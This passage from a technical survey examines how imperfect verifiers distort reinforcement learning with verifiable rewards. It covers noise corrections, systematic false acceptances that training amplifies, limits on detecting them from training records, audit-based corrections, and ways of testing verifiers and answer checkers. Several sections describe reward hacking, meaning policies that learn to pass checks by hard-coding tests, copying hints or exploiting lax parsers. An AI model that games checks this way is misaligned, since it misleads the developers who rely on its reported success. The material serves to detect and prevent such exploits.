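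According to the theory, the policy still improves. The average advantage is +2.59 for a correct output and −0.05 for a wrong one. Wrong outputs receive most of the reward because there are so many of them, but each one is more likely to be penalized than reinforced.

This holds only on average. About 59% of groups of sixteen contain no correct output but at least one wrong output that the verifier accepts. The update from such a group reinforces only mistakes. Over many groups, these effects cancel if the verifier's errors are random, because each group reinforces different mistakes, but they add up if the verifier keeps accepting the same mistake.

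### Corrections that use the error rates

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to adjust training for random errors.

Their *backward correction* replaces the reward *r* with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-f}{J}.$$

The correction needs both error rates, the false-acceptance rate *f* and the false-rejection rate 1 − *t*. In the example above, an accepted output gets a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.85 ≈ 1.06 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.85 ≈ −0.12. Correct outputs then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as with a perfect verifier. The drawback is that the correction divides by J. If J is 0.1, this multiplies the random variation in the reward by ten, and a small mistake in the estimated rates has a large effect.

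The *forward correction* needs only the false-rejection rate. It gives an accepted output the weight 1 − *t* and a rejected output the weight −*t*, which are +0.05 and −0.95 in the example. The weights of correct outputs average zero, and those of wrong outputs average −*J*. The policy therefore learns only by moving away from wrong outputs, which makes correct outputs more likely because probabilities add up to one. The average update is *J* times the update a perfect verifier would give.

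Standard GRPO would cancel both corrections. Each one multiplies the reward by a constant and adds another constant, and GRPO removes this when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this standardisation and use the corrected values directly.

If the errors are random, the uncorrected update is scaled down by a factor of J but still points in the right direction on average, so it is not obvious why the corrections should help. Cai and colleagues point to practical features of training that the averages leave out, such as small batches, the clipping of large updates and the penalty for leaving the reference model. Part of the gain may also come from leaving out the standardisation. To separate the two explanations, one would have to train on noisy rewards with no correction and no standardisation, and none of the five conditions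 in their synthetic-noise experiment does this.

The corrections nevertheless produce large gains in some settings. In one test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the answer's format, so J was positive for both formats (0.75 and 0.35). Yet uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. Uncorrected training also lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that the training did not target, from 60.7% to 50.0%. With either correction, the score stayed at about its original level. The losses without correction are hard to reconcile with the prediction that a verifier with positive J only slows learning.

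Cai and colleagues also tried the forward correction on the errors of a real rule-based checker. They sent a tenth of its rejected answers to a small language model for a second opinion and used the results to estimate the false-rejection rate during training. Compared with the checker's uncorrected reward, this improved average scores by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points across four models. Giving the reward whenever the second opinion was favourable did worse than using the checker alone for three of the four models.

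### A wrong pattern that always passes

The next verifier makes a different kind of error. As before, 2% of outputs are correct, and it accepts all of them. It also always accepts another 1% that follow one wrong pattern, such as returning the last element of the list, and rejects the remaining 97%. Then *t* = 1, *f* = 0.01/0.98 ≈ 0.01 and J ≈ 0.99. Judged by J, this verifier is better than the previous one, but a third of its rewards go to the wrong pattern.

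J does not reflect this because *f* is an average over all wrong outputs. In the earlier example, every wrong output had the same 10% chance of passing, so training favored none of them over the others. Here, the average advantage of a wrong output is −0.12, but wrong outputs with the pattern get +5.7, the same as correct outputs, while the rejected ones get −0.18. Gupta and Joshi point out that training can teach a policy to exploit a systematic error like this one, whereas a random error has no trigger for the policy to learn.

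The value of *f* also changes as the policy changes. Training removes the outputs that the verifier rejects, so the pattern makes up a growing share of the remaining wrong outputs. When only accepted outputs are left, *f* = 1 and J = 0, even though the verifier hasn't changed. A J measured before training can therefore be very inaccurate by the end.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out how training changes a policy that has one score each for the correct output, a wrong pattern that the verifier accepts, and an output that it rejects. The correct output and the pattern have the same advantage, but each score moves in proportion to the output's probability, so the score of the more common one rises faster. If the policy starts with 2% correct and 1% following the pattern, about 97% of its outputs are correct by the time the verifier accepts 99% of them.

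If we swap the two starting figures, J is still 0.98. But by the time the verifier accepts 99% of the outputs, 97% of all outputs follow the pattern and only 2% are correct. The share of correct outputs first rises from 1% to about 7% and then falls, while the average reward rises throughout.

Corrections based on error rates do not help here. Even with the exact values of *t* and *f*, the backward correction gives every accepted output a reward of 1, including those that follow the pattern. Any correction that depends only on the verdict has this problem, because outputs that follow the pattern get the same verdict as correct ones. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs assume the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the output is correct, not on the rest of its content. When this assumption fails, the update keeps a bias equal to the covariance between the verifier's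 errors and the features of the output that training reinforces. Their format-dependent test breaks the assumption, but it varied only the false-rejection rate by format, so the policy could not get wrong outputs accepted more often by changing format.

### When the share of accepted errors grows

Real policies are more complicated than one with three separate scores, because a change to one parameter affects many outputs at once. Moya and colleagues derive a condition that allows for this. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output, and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in continuous time. Let *m* again be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts, and let *h* be the share of those that are wrong. The share of correct outputs is then *m*(1 − *h*). Training always increases *m*, but the share of correct outputs falls whenever

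$$m\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{dm}{dt},$$

that is, when the shift towards accepted errors costs more than the rise in acceptance brings in.

To find out when *h* grows, they sort outputs into correct ones (*G*), accepted errors (*H*) and rejected ones (*N*). For each group, let *s* be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the group more common. The odds of *H* against *G* grow if the reward gradient *g* points more towards *s<sub>H</sub>* than towards *s<sub>G</sub>*. The reward gradient itself is

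$$g = m(1-m)\,[(1-h)s_G + h\,s_H - s_N].$$

Taking the dot product with *s<sub>H</sub>* − *s<sub>G</sub>* shows that *h* grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The second term is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the reward, so the more common they are, the more strongly training favours them. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if whatever distinguishes correct outputs from rejected ones is even more pronounced in the accepted errors. For example, if most rejected programs crash because they are too complicated, training favours simple programs, and a program that returns the last element is simpler than most correct ones. If the accepted errors resemble the rejected outputs, the first term is negative and may be large enough to reverse the growth.

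Moya and colleagues checked this in a simulation with eight prompts, 48 possible outputs per prompt, and four parameters shared across prompts. The verifier accepted two thirds of outputs at the start. When 10% of the accepted outputs were wrong, training increased both reward and correctness. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. At 50%, it fell from the beginning, even though J started at 0.5.

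They then fixed the starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected outputs. The second term always started at 1.2, while the first started at +1, −1 or −3. Correctness began to fall early in the +1 case and later in the −1 case, and it never fell in the −3 case. J started at 0.625 in all three. J, and even the exact share of accepted errors, are therefore not enough to predict whether training will help. The outcome also depends on how the policy generalises from one output to another, which is hard to measure for a large model.

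### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to detect errors the verifier accepted from the training record alone. They allow the record to contain every prompt, output, verdict, parameter and gradient, and assume only that it contains no information about correctness beyond the verdicts.

The proofs compare two possible definitions of correctness that fit the same verdicts. Suppose the policy sometimes writes a program that returns the largest number and sometimes one that returns the last element, and both pass the three original tests. Which program is wrong depends on whether the task is to find the largest number or the last element. The tests give the same verdicts in both cases, so with the same random choices, training makes the same updates and leaves the same record.

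1. *Detection.* Compare a case in which every accepted output is correct with one in which some are wrong. The records are identical, so a monitor raises an alarm equally often in both. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.
2. *Identification.* Suppose the monitor is told that errors exist and has to say whether a given accepted output is one of them. Swapping the correct outputs with the errors leaves the record unchanged but reverses the right answer. The monitor is therefore wrong at least half the time under one of the two truths.
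3. *Control.* Suppose a method adjusts training to make accepted errors less common without making correct outputs less common. After the swap, the same adjustment makes correct outputs less common. No method can succeed under both truths.

The third result is that the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model limits how much the frequency of wrong answers the verifier accepts can change, but not whether it rises or falls. If the policy has already become more accurate than the reference, pulling it back makes it less accurate.

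These results concern guarantees that hold for every possible definition of correctness. In practice, if the prompt is "return the largest number", a person or a language model that understands it can tell which program is wrong. The proofs exclude such knowledge, so they do not show that monitoring fails on any particular task. They do show that reward curves, gradient sizes and output probabilities can't be enough by themselves, however much data a developer collects.

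### Correcting with audited outputs

To get around this limit, Moya and colleagues add *audits*, which reveal whether an accepted output is correct. A simple correction is to push the policy away from the errors that the audits find. In a simulation with a neural network, this at first made correct outputs less common as well as errors, because the two share parameters.

Their *projected audit correction* removes the part of the push that would affect the overall acceptance rate. Let *a* be the gradient of the probability of the audited errors. The correction subtracts from *a* its component along the reward gradient *g*, and moves the parameters against what is left, *a*<sub>⊥</sub>:

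$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = g - \lambda\,a_\perp,$$

where θ stands for the parameters and λ sets the strength. For the moment, acceptance grows as fast as it would have without the correction. Since every accepted output is either correct or an error, any probability that the correction takes from the errors goes to correct outputs. If the audits cover every accepted error that the policy produces, errors become less common and correct outputs more common whenever

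$$\lambda\,\lVert a_\perp\rVert^2 > a\cdot g,$$

so that the correction outweighs the verifier's push towards errors. The guarantee also needs accurate audits, exact gradients and a verifier with no false rejections. If the verifier does reject some correct outputs, total correctness can fall even while accepted errors become rarer.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The task was to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying it always passed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct outputs, 30% wrong outputs that the verifier accepted, and 40% outputs that it rejected. If the model reproduced that mixture, J started at about 0.57.

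After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted output, 97.2% were correct. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted outputs instead gave 95.2%.

The result with partial audits is more useful, since a developer who could audit everything could use the audits as the reward. The result may depend on how simple the task is. It had one obvious shortcut, so each audited error provided information about nearly all the others. If a policy had hundreds of unrelated shortcuts, an audit of a quarter of the outputs might include few examples of some of them. When the audits are a random sample, the developer can give each audited error more weight to account for the errors that weren't audited. The estimate is then right on average, but it becomes noisy when audits are rare.

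Auditing accepted outputs is an efficient way to find a pattern like the one in the 2%-and-1% example. A random sample of ten accepted outputs has a 98% chance of including the pattern, compared with 10% for a random sample of ten wrong outputs. But correcting a whole training run takes far more labels. If the verifier had accepted half of R1-Zero's 5.3 million outputs, auditing a quarter of those would have required about 660,000 labels, each from a source more reliable than the verifier.

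## How a verifier is tested: planted faults, equivalent answers, fuzzing and sampling

A developer can find a verifier's mistakes without hundreds of thousands of labels by constructing outputs that are already known to be right or wrong. Breaking a correct program usually produces a wrong one, which the verifier should reject. Rewriting a correct answer in another form produces one that the verifier should accept. The developer can run these tests before training, before any policy has learned from the verifier's errors. The tests can prove that an error exists, but the developer needs a labeled sample of real outputs to estimate how often errors occur.

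### Planting faults in a correct program

*Mutation analysis* starts from a correct program, usually the reference solution, and makes many copies, called *mutants*, each with one small change. Typical changes are swapping one operator for another, forcing a condition to be true, altering a constant or deleting a line. The tester runs the test suite on every mutant. A suite *kills* a mutant if at least one test fails, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants it kills.

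Here is a correct program for the largest-number task:

```
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The original suite expects 3 for [1,2,3], 5 for [5] and 4 for [0,4].

| Change to `x > best` | What the mutant returns | Three original tests | With [3,1]→3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x < best` | Smallest number | Killed | Killed |
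| `True` | Last element | Survives | Killed |
| `x >= best` | Largest number | Survives | Survives |

The second mutant is the earlier program that returns the last element. It survives, which is a false acceptance by the suite. The third is an *equivalent mutant*, which gives the right result for every list, so the suite is right to accept it. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so a person has to inspect the survivors.

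Researchers often avoid this work by assuming that any mutant the full test suite misses is equivalent. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) did so in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, and classed 35% of one program's mutants as equivalent. That may be acceptable for comparing parts of a suite with the whole. But a developer checking a reward needs to find the faulty mutants that the tests accept, and this assumption would count them all as equivalent.

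With [3,1] added, the suite kills both mutants that can be killed. It still accepts the program that returns the larger of the first and last elements. No single small edit to this loop produces that program.

### Mutation score and real faults

A mutation score is useful only if test suites that kill more mutants also catch more real faults. Andrews (2005) concluded that generated mutants resemble real faults, but that faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones.

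*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each fault, the researchers built pairs of test suites that were identical except that one had an extra test that exposed the fault. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the suite with the extra test should also detect more mutants. It did in 75% of the 480 pairs. Statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that the tests run, rose in only 46%.

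For 73% of the faults, a test that exposed the fault also killed at least one additional mutant. Another 10% would have needed stronger or new kinds of edit to produce such a mutant. The remaining 17% had no obvious counterpart among small edits, and more than half of these were mistakes in the algorithm itself. A policy that cannot solve a task probably writes many programs with such mistakes, so a high mutation score may overstate how well a test suite catches the policy's incorrect programs.

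Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that Just and colleagues had ignored the size of the test suites. A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and detect more faults, so the two can rise together even if they are otherwise only weakly related. Papadakis and colleagues drew thousands of random suites for each of 231 faults in Java programs and 68 in C programs. When suite size varied, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

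Yet the suites with the highest scores were clearly better. For the faults where the difference was statistically significant, the top-scoring tenth of suites outperformed random suites of the same size by an average of 11% for Java and 46% for C. Part of the explanation is that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real fault, so the score mostly counts mutants unrelated to it.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) replied in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, which Just co-wrote, that correlations at a fixed suite size are misleading. A suite either detects a given fault or does not, and if nearly every suite detects it, the correlation has to be low even when the mutation score is a good guide. Of the 6,068 tests available for one Java fault, 23 detect it. A suite made of a random tenth of these tests has a 91% chance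 of including at least one of the 23, which limits the correlation to about 0.56.

Chen and colleagues built test suites by adding tests one at a time. One rule kept a test only if it ran new code, and another kept it only if it killed a new mutant. Both rules beat random selection for suites of the same size. The best approach was to select for coverage until no test could add any, then select for mutants. Surviving mutants are therefore a good source of ideas for new tests when developing a verifier. But a suite that kills 95% of mutants will not necessarily catch 95% of a policy's wrong programs.

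### Why coverage is a weak guide

Coverage records whether a test ran a line, but not whether a wrong result from that line would make the test fail. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' tests for five Java systems and measured how many mutants each suite killed. Suites with higher coverage generally killed more, but among suites of equal size the correlation was only low to moderate. Controlling for size lowered it from at least 0.80 to about zero for the date and time library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for the Microsoft document library Apache POI. Stricter kinds of coverage, which count branches or combinations of conditions, were no more informative than statement coverage.

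Chen and colleagues, who include Holmes, criticize this result. They argue that nobody builds a test suite by picking a fixed number of tests at random, and that when size and coverage are so closely related, asking which one explains the faults found makes little sense. Inozemtseva and Holmes also used mutants instead of real faults. Still, the two papers agree that full coverage leaves many faults undetected. When Chen and colleagues cut suites down to the tests needed for full coverage, the suites lost much of their ability to detect real faults. Most suites cut down to the tests needed to kill the mutants kept that ability.

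Coverage has a further weakness when the suite is a reward, because a developer can measure it only on programs that already exist, typically the reference solution. The policy's programs have different lines and branches. One of them could contain a special case for lists longer than 100, and a suite that runs every line of the reference solution might never reach it.

*CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses coverage as a training target. It trains a small model to write unit tests, and rewards tests that pass on a correct solution according to how many of that solution's branches they run. The reward does not depend on whether the tests fail on a wrong program, which a mutation score would measure.

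Mutation analysis exposes only false acceptances. *Test Oracle Assessment and Improvement* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2016) combined it with a search for false rejections, to improve the assertions that programmers write into their code as checks. A tool generates inputs to find a correct program state in which the assertion fails, and plants faults to find a wrong state in which it passes. A developer uses each counterexample to rewrite the assertion, and then the tool searches again. On five real-world subjects, this raised the assertions' fault-detection rate by 48.6% on average. *GAssert* later automated the rewriting. Alternating between the two searches also matters for a reward, because fixing a false acceptance can easily introduce a false rejection.

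### Rewriting answers whose correctness is known

*Metamorphic testing* checks relations between a program's results, like the earlier rule about shuffled lists. For a verifier, the most useful relation is that two equivalent outputs should get the same verdict. The method has three steps:

1. Take an output that the verifier accepts, such as the answer 1/2.
2. Rewrite it without changing its meaning, for example as 0.5 or 2/4. If the output is a program, rename its variables or turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop.
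3. Run the verifier on the new version and compare the verdicts.

If a verifier gives different verdicts on two equivalent answers, at least one verdict is wrong, and the tester knows this without a label. If the original answer is known to be correct, the verifier has made a false rejection. To find false acceptances, the tester makes changes that should turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If a checker accepts 1/2 and still accepts the answer after it is changed to 1/3, it has made at least one false acceptance.

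Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a checker that accepts everything also gives the same verdict on every pair of equivalent answers. A developer therefore needs both kinds of rewrite.

The rewrite must also preserve correctness under the task's rules. For example, 0.333 is equivalent to 1/3 only if the task permits rounding. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) calls a relation unsound if it holds for only some inputs. Such relations raise false alarms, but they sometimes find faults that sound ones miss.

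In the experiments that Patel and Hierons reviewed, metamorphic testing caught between 5% and 100% of planted faults. Using several relations worked better than using one, and it was hard to predict which would work best. One experiment compared nine relations on 16 faults. The logically weakest relation, which others implied, had the highest detection rate for 15 of the faults, while the strongest had the lowest rate for 13. These results favor trying a variety of rewrites over looking for the single most demanding one.

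### Comparing independent implementations

*Differential testing* runs the same input through two or more programs that should behave alike and looks for disagreements. A developer can give the same responses to two answer checkers, or compare the outputs of a second programmer's solution with the suite's expected values. This can expose errors of either kind. A disagreement means that at least one program is wrong or that the specification allows more than one result. If two careful programmers return different things for an empty list, the fault is probably in the task description.

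Someone still has to determine which program is right. With three or more programs, a majority vote can suggest where to look for the error, but Patel and Hierons point out that a correct program can be outvoted.

The method cannot reveal a mistake that all the programs share. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, measured how often programs fail together. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defence decision, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Individually, the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and on two of those inputs eight failed. Programs failed together far more often than would be expected if their failures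 had been independent.

Suppose two verifiers each accept 1% of wrong outputs. If their errors are independent, 0.01% of wrong outputs pass both. If they make exactly the same errors, 1% pass both, and the second verifier adds no protection.

Patel and Hierons list ways to make shared mistakes less likely, such as using separate teams, different algorithms and different programming languages. None eliminates shared mistakes, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Two checkers that call the same algebra library, or two test suites that the same language model wrote, are unlikely to be close to independent. Shi and colleagues derive a bound on how reliably a vote among test suites picks a correct program, assuming the suites are independent. One model writes all the suites, so the actual reliability may be lower than the bound.

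### Searching for wrong outputs that pass

*Fuzzing* means generating many inputs to try to make a program misbehave. When the program is a verifier, the goal is to find wrong outputs that it accepts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested how well this works on three kinds of task: arithmetic answers, short Python functions and tool calls. A tool call is a request from a model to another program, here written in JSON, a structured text format.

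For each kind of task, Ray wrote a deliberately faulty verifier and a stricter one. The faulty arithmetic verifier compared the first number in the response with the answer key. The faulty tool-call verifier checked that the required fields were present but not what they contained. The faulty code verifier ran only the visible tests and also accepted a program that merely printed the expected result.

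A generator then took tasks with known answers and produced outputs from a list of categories, such as contradictory answers, wrong tool names and functions that hard-code the visible tests. Each output was labelled correct or incorrect. Ray ran both verifiers on every output and logged those that the faulty one accepted and the strict one rejected. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Task | Wrong outputs per run | Accepted by faulty verifier | Accepted by strict verifier |
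|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python functions | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

These percentages are weak evidence about verifiers in actual use, because Ray chose both the faults and the outputs that would trigger them. The effects of the individual repairs are more informative. For arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false acceptances from 100 to 28. A check for contradictory answers removed none of the 28, but a tighter numerical tolerance removed them all. For Python functions, ignoring printed text cut false acceptances from 55 to 26, and hidden tests eliminated the rest. The verifier for tool calls needed five successive repairs, and 62 of the 500 wrong outputs still passed after the fourth.

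The tool-call and Python sets contained no correct outputs, so a verifier that rejected everything would also have scored zero in the last column. Only the arithmetic set, with 80 correct outputs per run, could have exposed false rejections. A separate test used 20 programs for four tasks in the style of a coding benchmark. Both verifiers accepted the four correct programs, but the faulty one also accepted all 16 wrong programs, while the strict one accepted none of them.

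A verifier can also reject wrong outputs for irrelevant reasons. Ray tested jsonschema, an open-source validator, on 80 wrong tool calls. It accepted none, but only because it could not parse any of them, so the test doesn't show whether it would reject wrong tool calls that it can parse. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many outputs a verifier could parse and how many it accepted, alongside the false-acceptance rate.

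In 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, a random search given only the faulty verifier's reward found a wrong output that passed within its first two attempts. Every trial succeeded by the fourth attempt. Ray also trained a simple learner with one adjustable score for each type of output. With the faulty arithmetic verifier, its average reward reached 0.97, while only 17% of its outputs were correct by the strict verifier's standard. With the strict verifier as the reward, the average reward and the share of correct outputs were both 0.91.

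The learner chose from a fixed list in which accepted wrong outputs were common, so these speeds do not apply to a language model, which has to come up with an exploit itself. Ray acknowledges this and adds that the generated outputs do not represent what a trained policy would write. A fuzzer finds only the types of error that somebody thought to generate or that its search happens to reach.

### Estimating an error rate from labelled samples

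To estimate how often a verifier will err in training, a developer needs outputs from the policy itself. The share of fuzzed outputs that pass does not measure this. The simplest procedure is to draw policy outputs at random, label each one with a method more reliable than the verifier, and count how many of the wrong ones the verifier accepted.

Suppose it accepted none of 300 wrong outputs. The true false-acceptance rate *p* could still be above zero. If the outputs are independent, the probability of seeing no false acceptance is

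$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

If a verifier accepts wrong outputs at a rate *p*, the probability that it accepts none of 300 independently sampled wrong outputs is (1 − *p*)^300. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 0.99% and lower when *p* is higher, so the 95% upper bound on the false acceptance rate is about 1%. In general, the bound after *n* wrong outputs and no false acceptances is roughly 3/*n*. If the verifier had accepted three of the 300, the upper bound would be about 2.6%.

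A rate of 1% may sound small, but training gives the policy many attempts. If it makes 64 independent wrong attempts at a problem, the probability that the verifier accepts at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 0.47.$$

If those 64 attempts form one GRPO group and exactly one passes, that wrong output gets an advantage of about +7.9. To keep the chance of any false acceptance in 64 attempts below 5%, the false-acceptance rate has to be below about 0.08%. Showing that it is would take a sample of about 3,700 labelled wrong outputs with no false acceptances.

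Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which is often false because outputs for the same task face the same tests. Suppose 1% of tasks have a suite that accepts everything and the rest have perfect suites. A sample of 300 wrong outputs has a 95% chance of including a task with a bad suite if each output comes from a different task, but only a 10% chance if they all come from ten tasks. In training, 64 attempts at a randomly chosen task would have a 1% chance of producing a false acceptance, rather than the 47% calculated under independence, but if the task had a bad suite, all 64 would pass. A developer should therefore spread the labels over as many tasks as possible.

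Drawing separate samples of accepted and rejected outputs gives estimates of both kinds of error. Suppose the verifier accepts 4,000 of 10,000 outputs. The developer labels 200 of the accepted ones and finds 10 wrong, then labels 200 of the rejected ones and finds 4 correct. Scaling up gives these estimates:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,800 | 200 |
| Rejected | 120 | 5,880 |

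The false-acceptance rate is 200/6,080, or 3.3%, and the false-rejection rate is 120/3,920, or 3.1%, so Youden's J is about 0.94. These figures are uncertain because the sample is small; the 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong runs from about 2.4% to 9%. Labelling errors also add uncertainty. If the labeller marks 2% of correct outputs as wrong, that accounts for about four of the ten apparent false acceptances.

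Sampling and fuzzing make up for each other's weaknesses. If one wrong output in 10,000 follows a pattern that the verifier accepts, a random sample of 300 wrong outputs has a 97% chance of missing it. Over 5.3 million wrong outputs, the verifier would reward the pattern about 530 times, even if training did not make it more common. A fuzzer that tries the right category would find the pattern at once but would not measure how rare it is.

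### Why a measured rate belongs to one model

As with the wrong pattern that always passes, a false-acceptance rate can change while the verifier stays the same. If a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of a model's wrong outputs are of type *k*, and the verifier accepts a share *f<sub>k</sub>* of that type, then

$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

The verifier determines each *f<sub>k</sub>*, but the model that writes the outputs determines the weights. Ray's test of math-verify, an open-source answer checker, is an extreme case. The checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs (17%). All ten gave the right number in ordinary prose without marking a final answer, which Ray's rules counted as wrong. The checker rejected all the other types of wrong output. It would therefore accept 100% of the wrong outputs from a policy that made only this mistake, and none from a policy that never made it.

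As models become more capable, a test suite's false-acceptance rate can rise even while wrong programs become a smaller share of what it accepts. Suppose half of an early model's programs for the largest-number task are wrong, and of those, 90% crash and 10% return the last element. The three original tests then accept 10% of the wrong programs, and these make up 9% of all accepted programs. A later model is wrong only 4% of the time, but all its wrong programs return the last element. The false-acceptance rate rises to 100%, while the share of accepted programs that are wrong falls to 4%. A developer who tracked only one of these figures would get a misleading picture of the change.

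The statistical bound of "below 1% with 95% confidence" applies only to outputs drawn in the same way as the sample, and training changes how the policy produces outputs. If the policy learns to trigger an error too rare to appear in the first sample, the bound no longer applies.

Rates for separate types of wrong output are likely to remain more useful than the overall average, because a developer can reweight them when the mixture shifts. Reweighting works only while outputs within a type remain similar and no new type appears, so drawing a new sample from the current policy at intervals during training is safer. The developer also needs a new sample after every repair to the verifier. If a developer finds three false acceptances among 300 outputs and fixes the verifier until it rejects all three, the absence of false acceptances in those 300 outputs does not establish a 1% bound on the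 false-acceptance rate, because the developer chose the repair to fit them.

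## Audits of answer checkers and proof benchmarks

Two audits published in 2026 looked for errors in verifiers that developers already use. One tested programs that check mathematical answers, and the other examined collections of theorem statements written for Lean.

### How an answer checker works

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the open-source answer checker that Ray tested, works in three steps. It first uses text patterns to find the final answer in the response. It tries the most specific patterns before the others and, if one matches several times, takes the last match. It then cleans up the text and converts it into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Finally, it compares the expression with the reference answer as text and as a number within a set precision, and tests whether the difference between the two simplifies to zero.

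Suppose the reference answer is 0.5 and the model correctly answers 1/2. Many models would write this in LaTeX, a typesetting language, as `\frac{1}{2}`. Math-Verify's LaTeX extractor recognises the fraction only inside markers such as dollar signs, so it finds nothing if the model leaves them out. Even if extraction succeeds, translation can fail if the model uses the shorter LaTeX form `\frac12` and the parser requires braces. If both steps succeed, a checker that compares text will still treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. A numerical comparison will match them, but it needs a tolerance to accept answers such as 0.333 for 1/3, and a tolerance of 0.01 would also accept the wrong answer 0.505 for 0.5.

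Such failures distorted a public ranking of open models. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the old checker looked for the answer in one fixed sentence and gave no credit to models that put it in a LaTeX box. It also read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as the number 0, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different. When Hugging Face re-graded all 3,751 models with Math-Verify, the models gained an average of 61 accepted answers out of 1,324, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores for DeepSeek's models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. Hugging Face did not report how many of the newly accepted answers were correct.

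For training, Hugging Face recommends stricter settings that do not repair malformed LaTeX, so that the model learns to write correct LaTeX. Math-Verify also deliberately rejects some answers that are equivalent to the reference. If the reference is the interval (1,2), it rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn the reward by repeating the question. This rule causes some false rejections to prevent a false acceptance that a model could exploit.

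### Rewrites that must be correct

An answer checker can reject a response that is identical to the reference answer. Hugging Face reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and blamed LaTeX parsing. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) later examined which forms of answer cause such failures.

Xin started with 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 from three mathematics datasets and 2,000 synthetic. A program applied 43 kinds of rewrite. Some preserve the meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing a fraction with an unreduced one. Others change it, such as adding one to a number. Running four checkers on the results gave 307,420 verdicts.

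This is metamorphic testing that starts from the reference answer. The reference is correct by definition, so a checker that rejects an equivalent rewrite of it has provably made a false rejection, and no human has to judge the case. This holds even if the reference is actually wrong, because a checker that follows it should still treat two forms of the same answer alike.

The proof holds only if the rewriting program has no bugs and the task allows the new form. Xin therefore listed which kinds of rewrite each checker is claimed to handle, and counted rejections as errors only for those kinds. Xin left boxed answers, units and introductory phrases such as "The answer is" out of the error counts, because whether a checker should handle them depends on how a developer uses the checker.

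The four configurations were Math-Verify with only its LaTeX extractor, Math-Verify with only its plain-expression extractor, a string normaliser derived from the *DeepSeekMath* code, and a cascade that compares answers as text, then as numbers, then with SymPy.

| Configuration | Accepted, rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted, all 31,266 equivalent rewrites | Main causes of failure on rewrites it claims to handle |
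|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | about 87% | Whitespace and punctuation (50%), fractions against decimals (32%) |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%), whitespace and punctuation (18%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93%), sets (4%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% | Whitespace and punctuation (74%), LaTeX math markers (23%) |

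Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a comparison on identical inputs, but each score covers only the rewrites that checker is supposed to handle, which number between 22,953 and 31,266. The third column uses Xin's figures for the excluded rewrites to compare all four checkers on the same inputs. The string normaliser no longer scores highest there, because it rejects every set and every unreduced fraction.

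The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 rewrites. Both reject `\frac{1}{2}` followed by a full stop when the reference is the same fraction without the full stop. Xin calls the LaTeX configuration the library's default, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, the default is both extractors together, which Xin did not test. People who use the default may therefore see fewer false rejections than either row shows.

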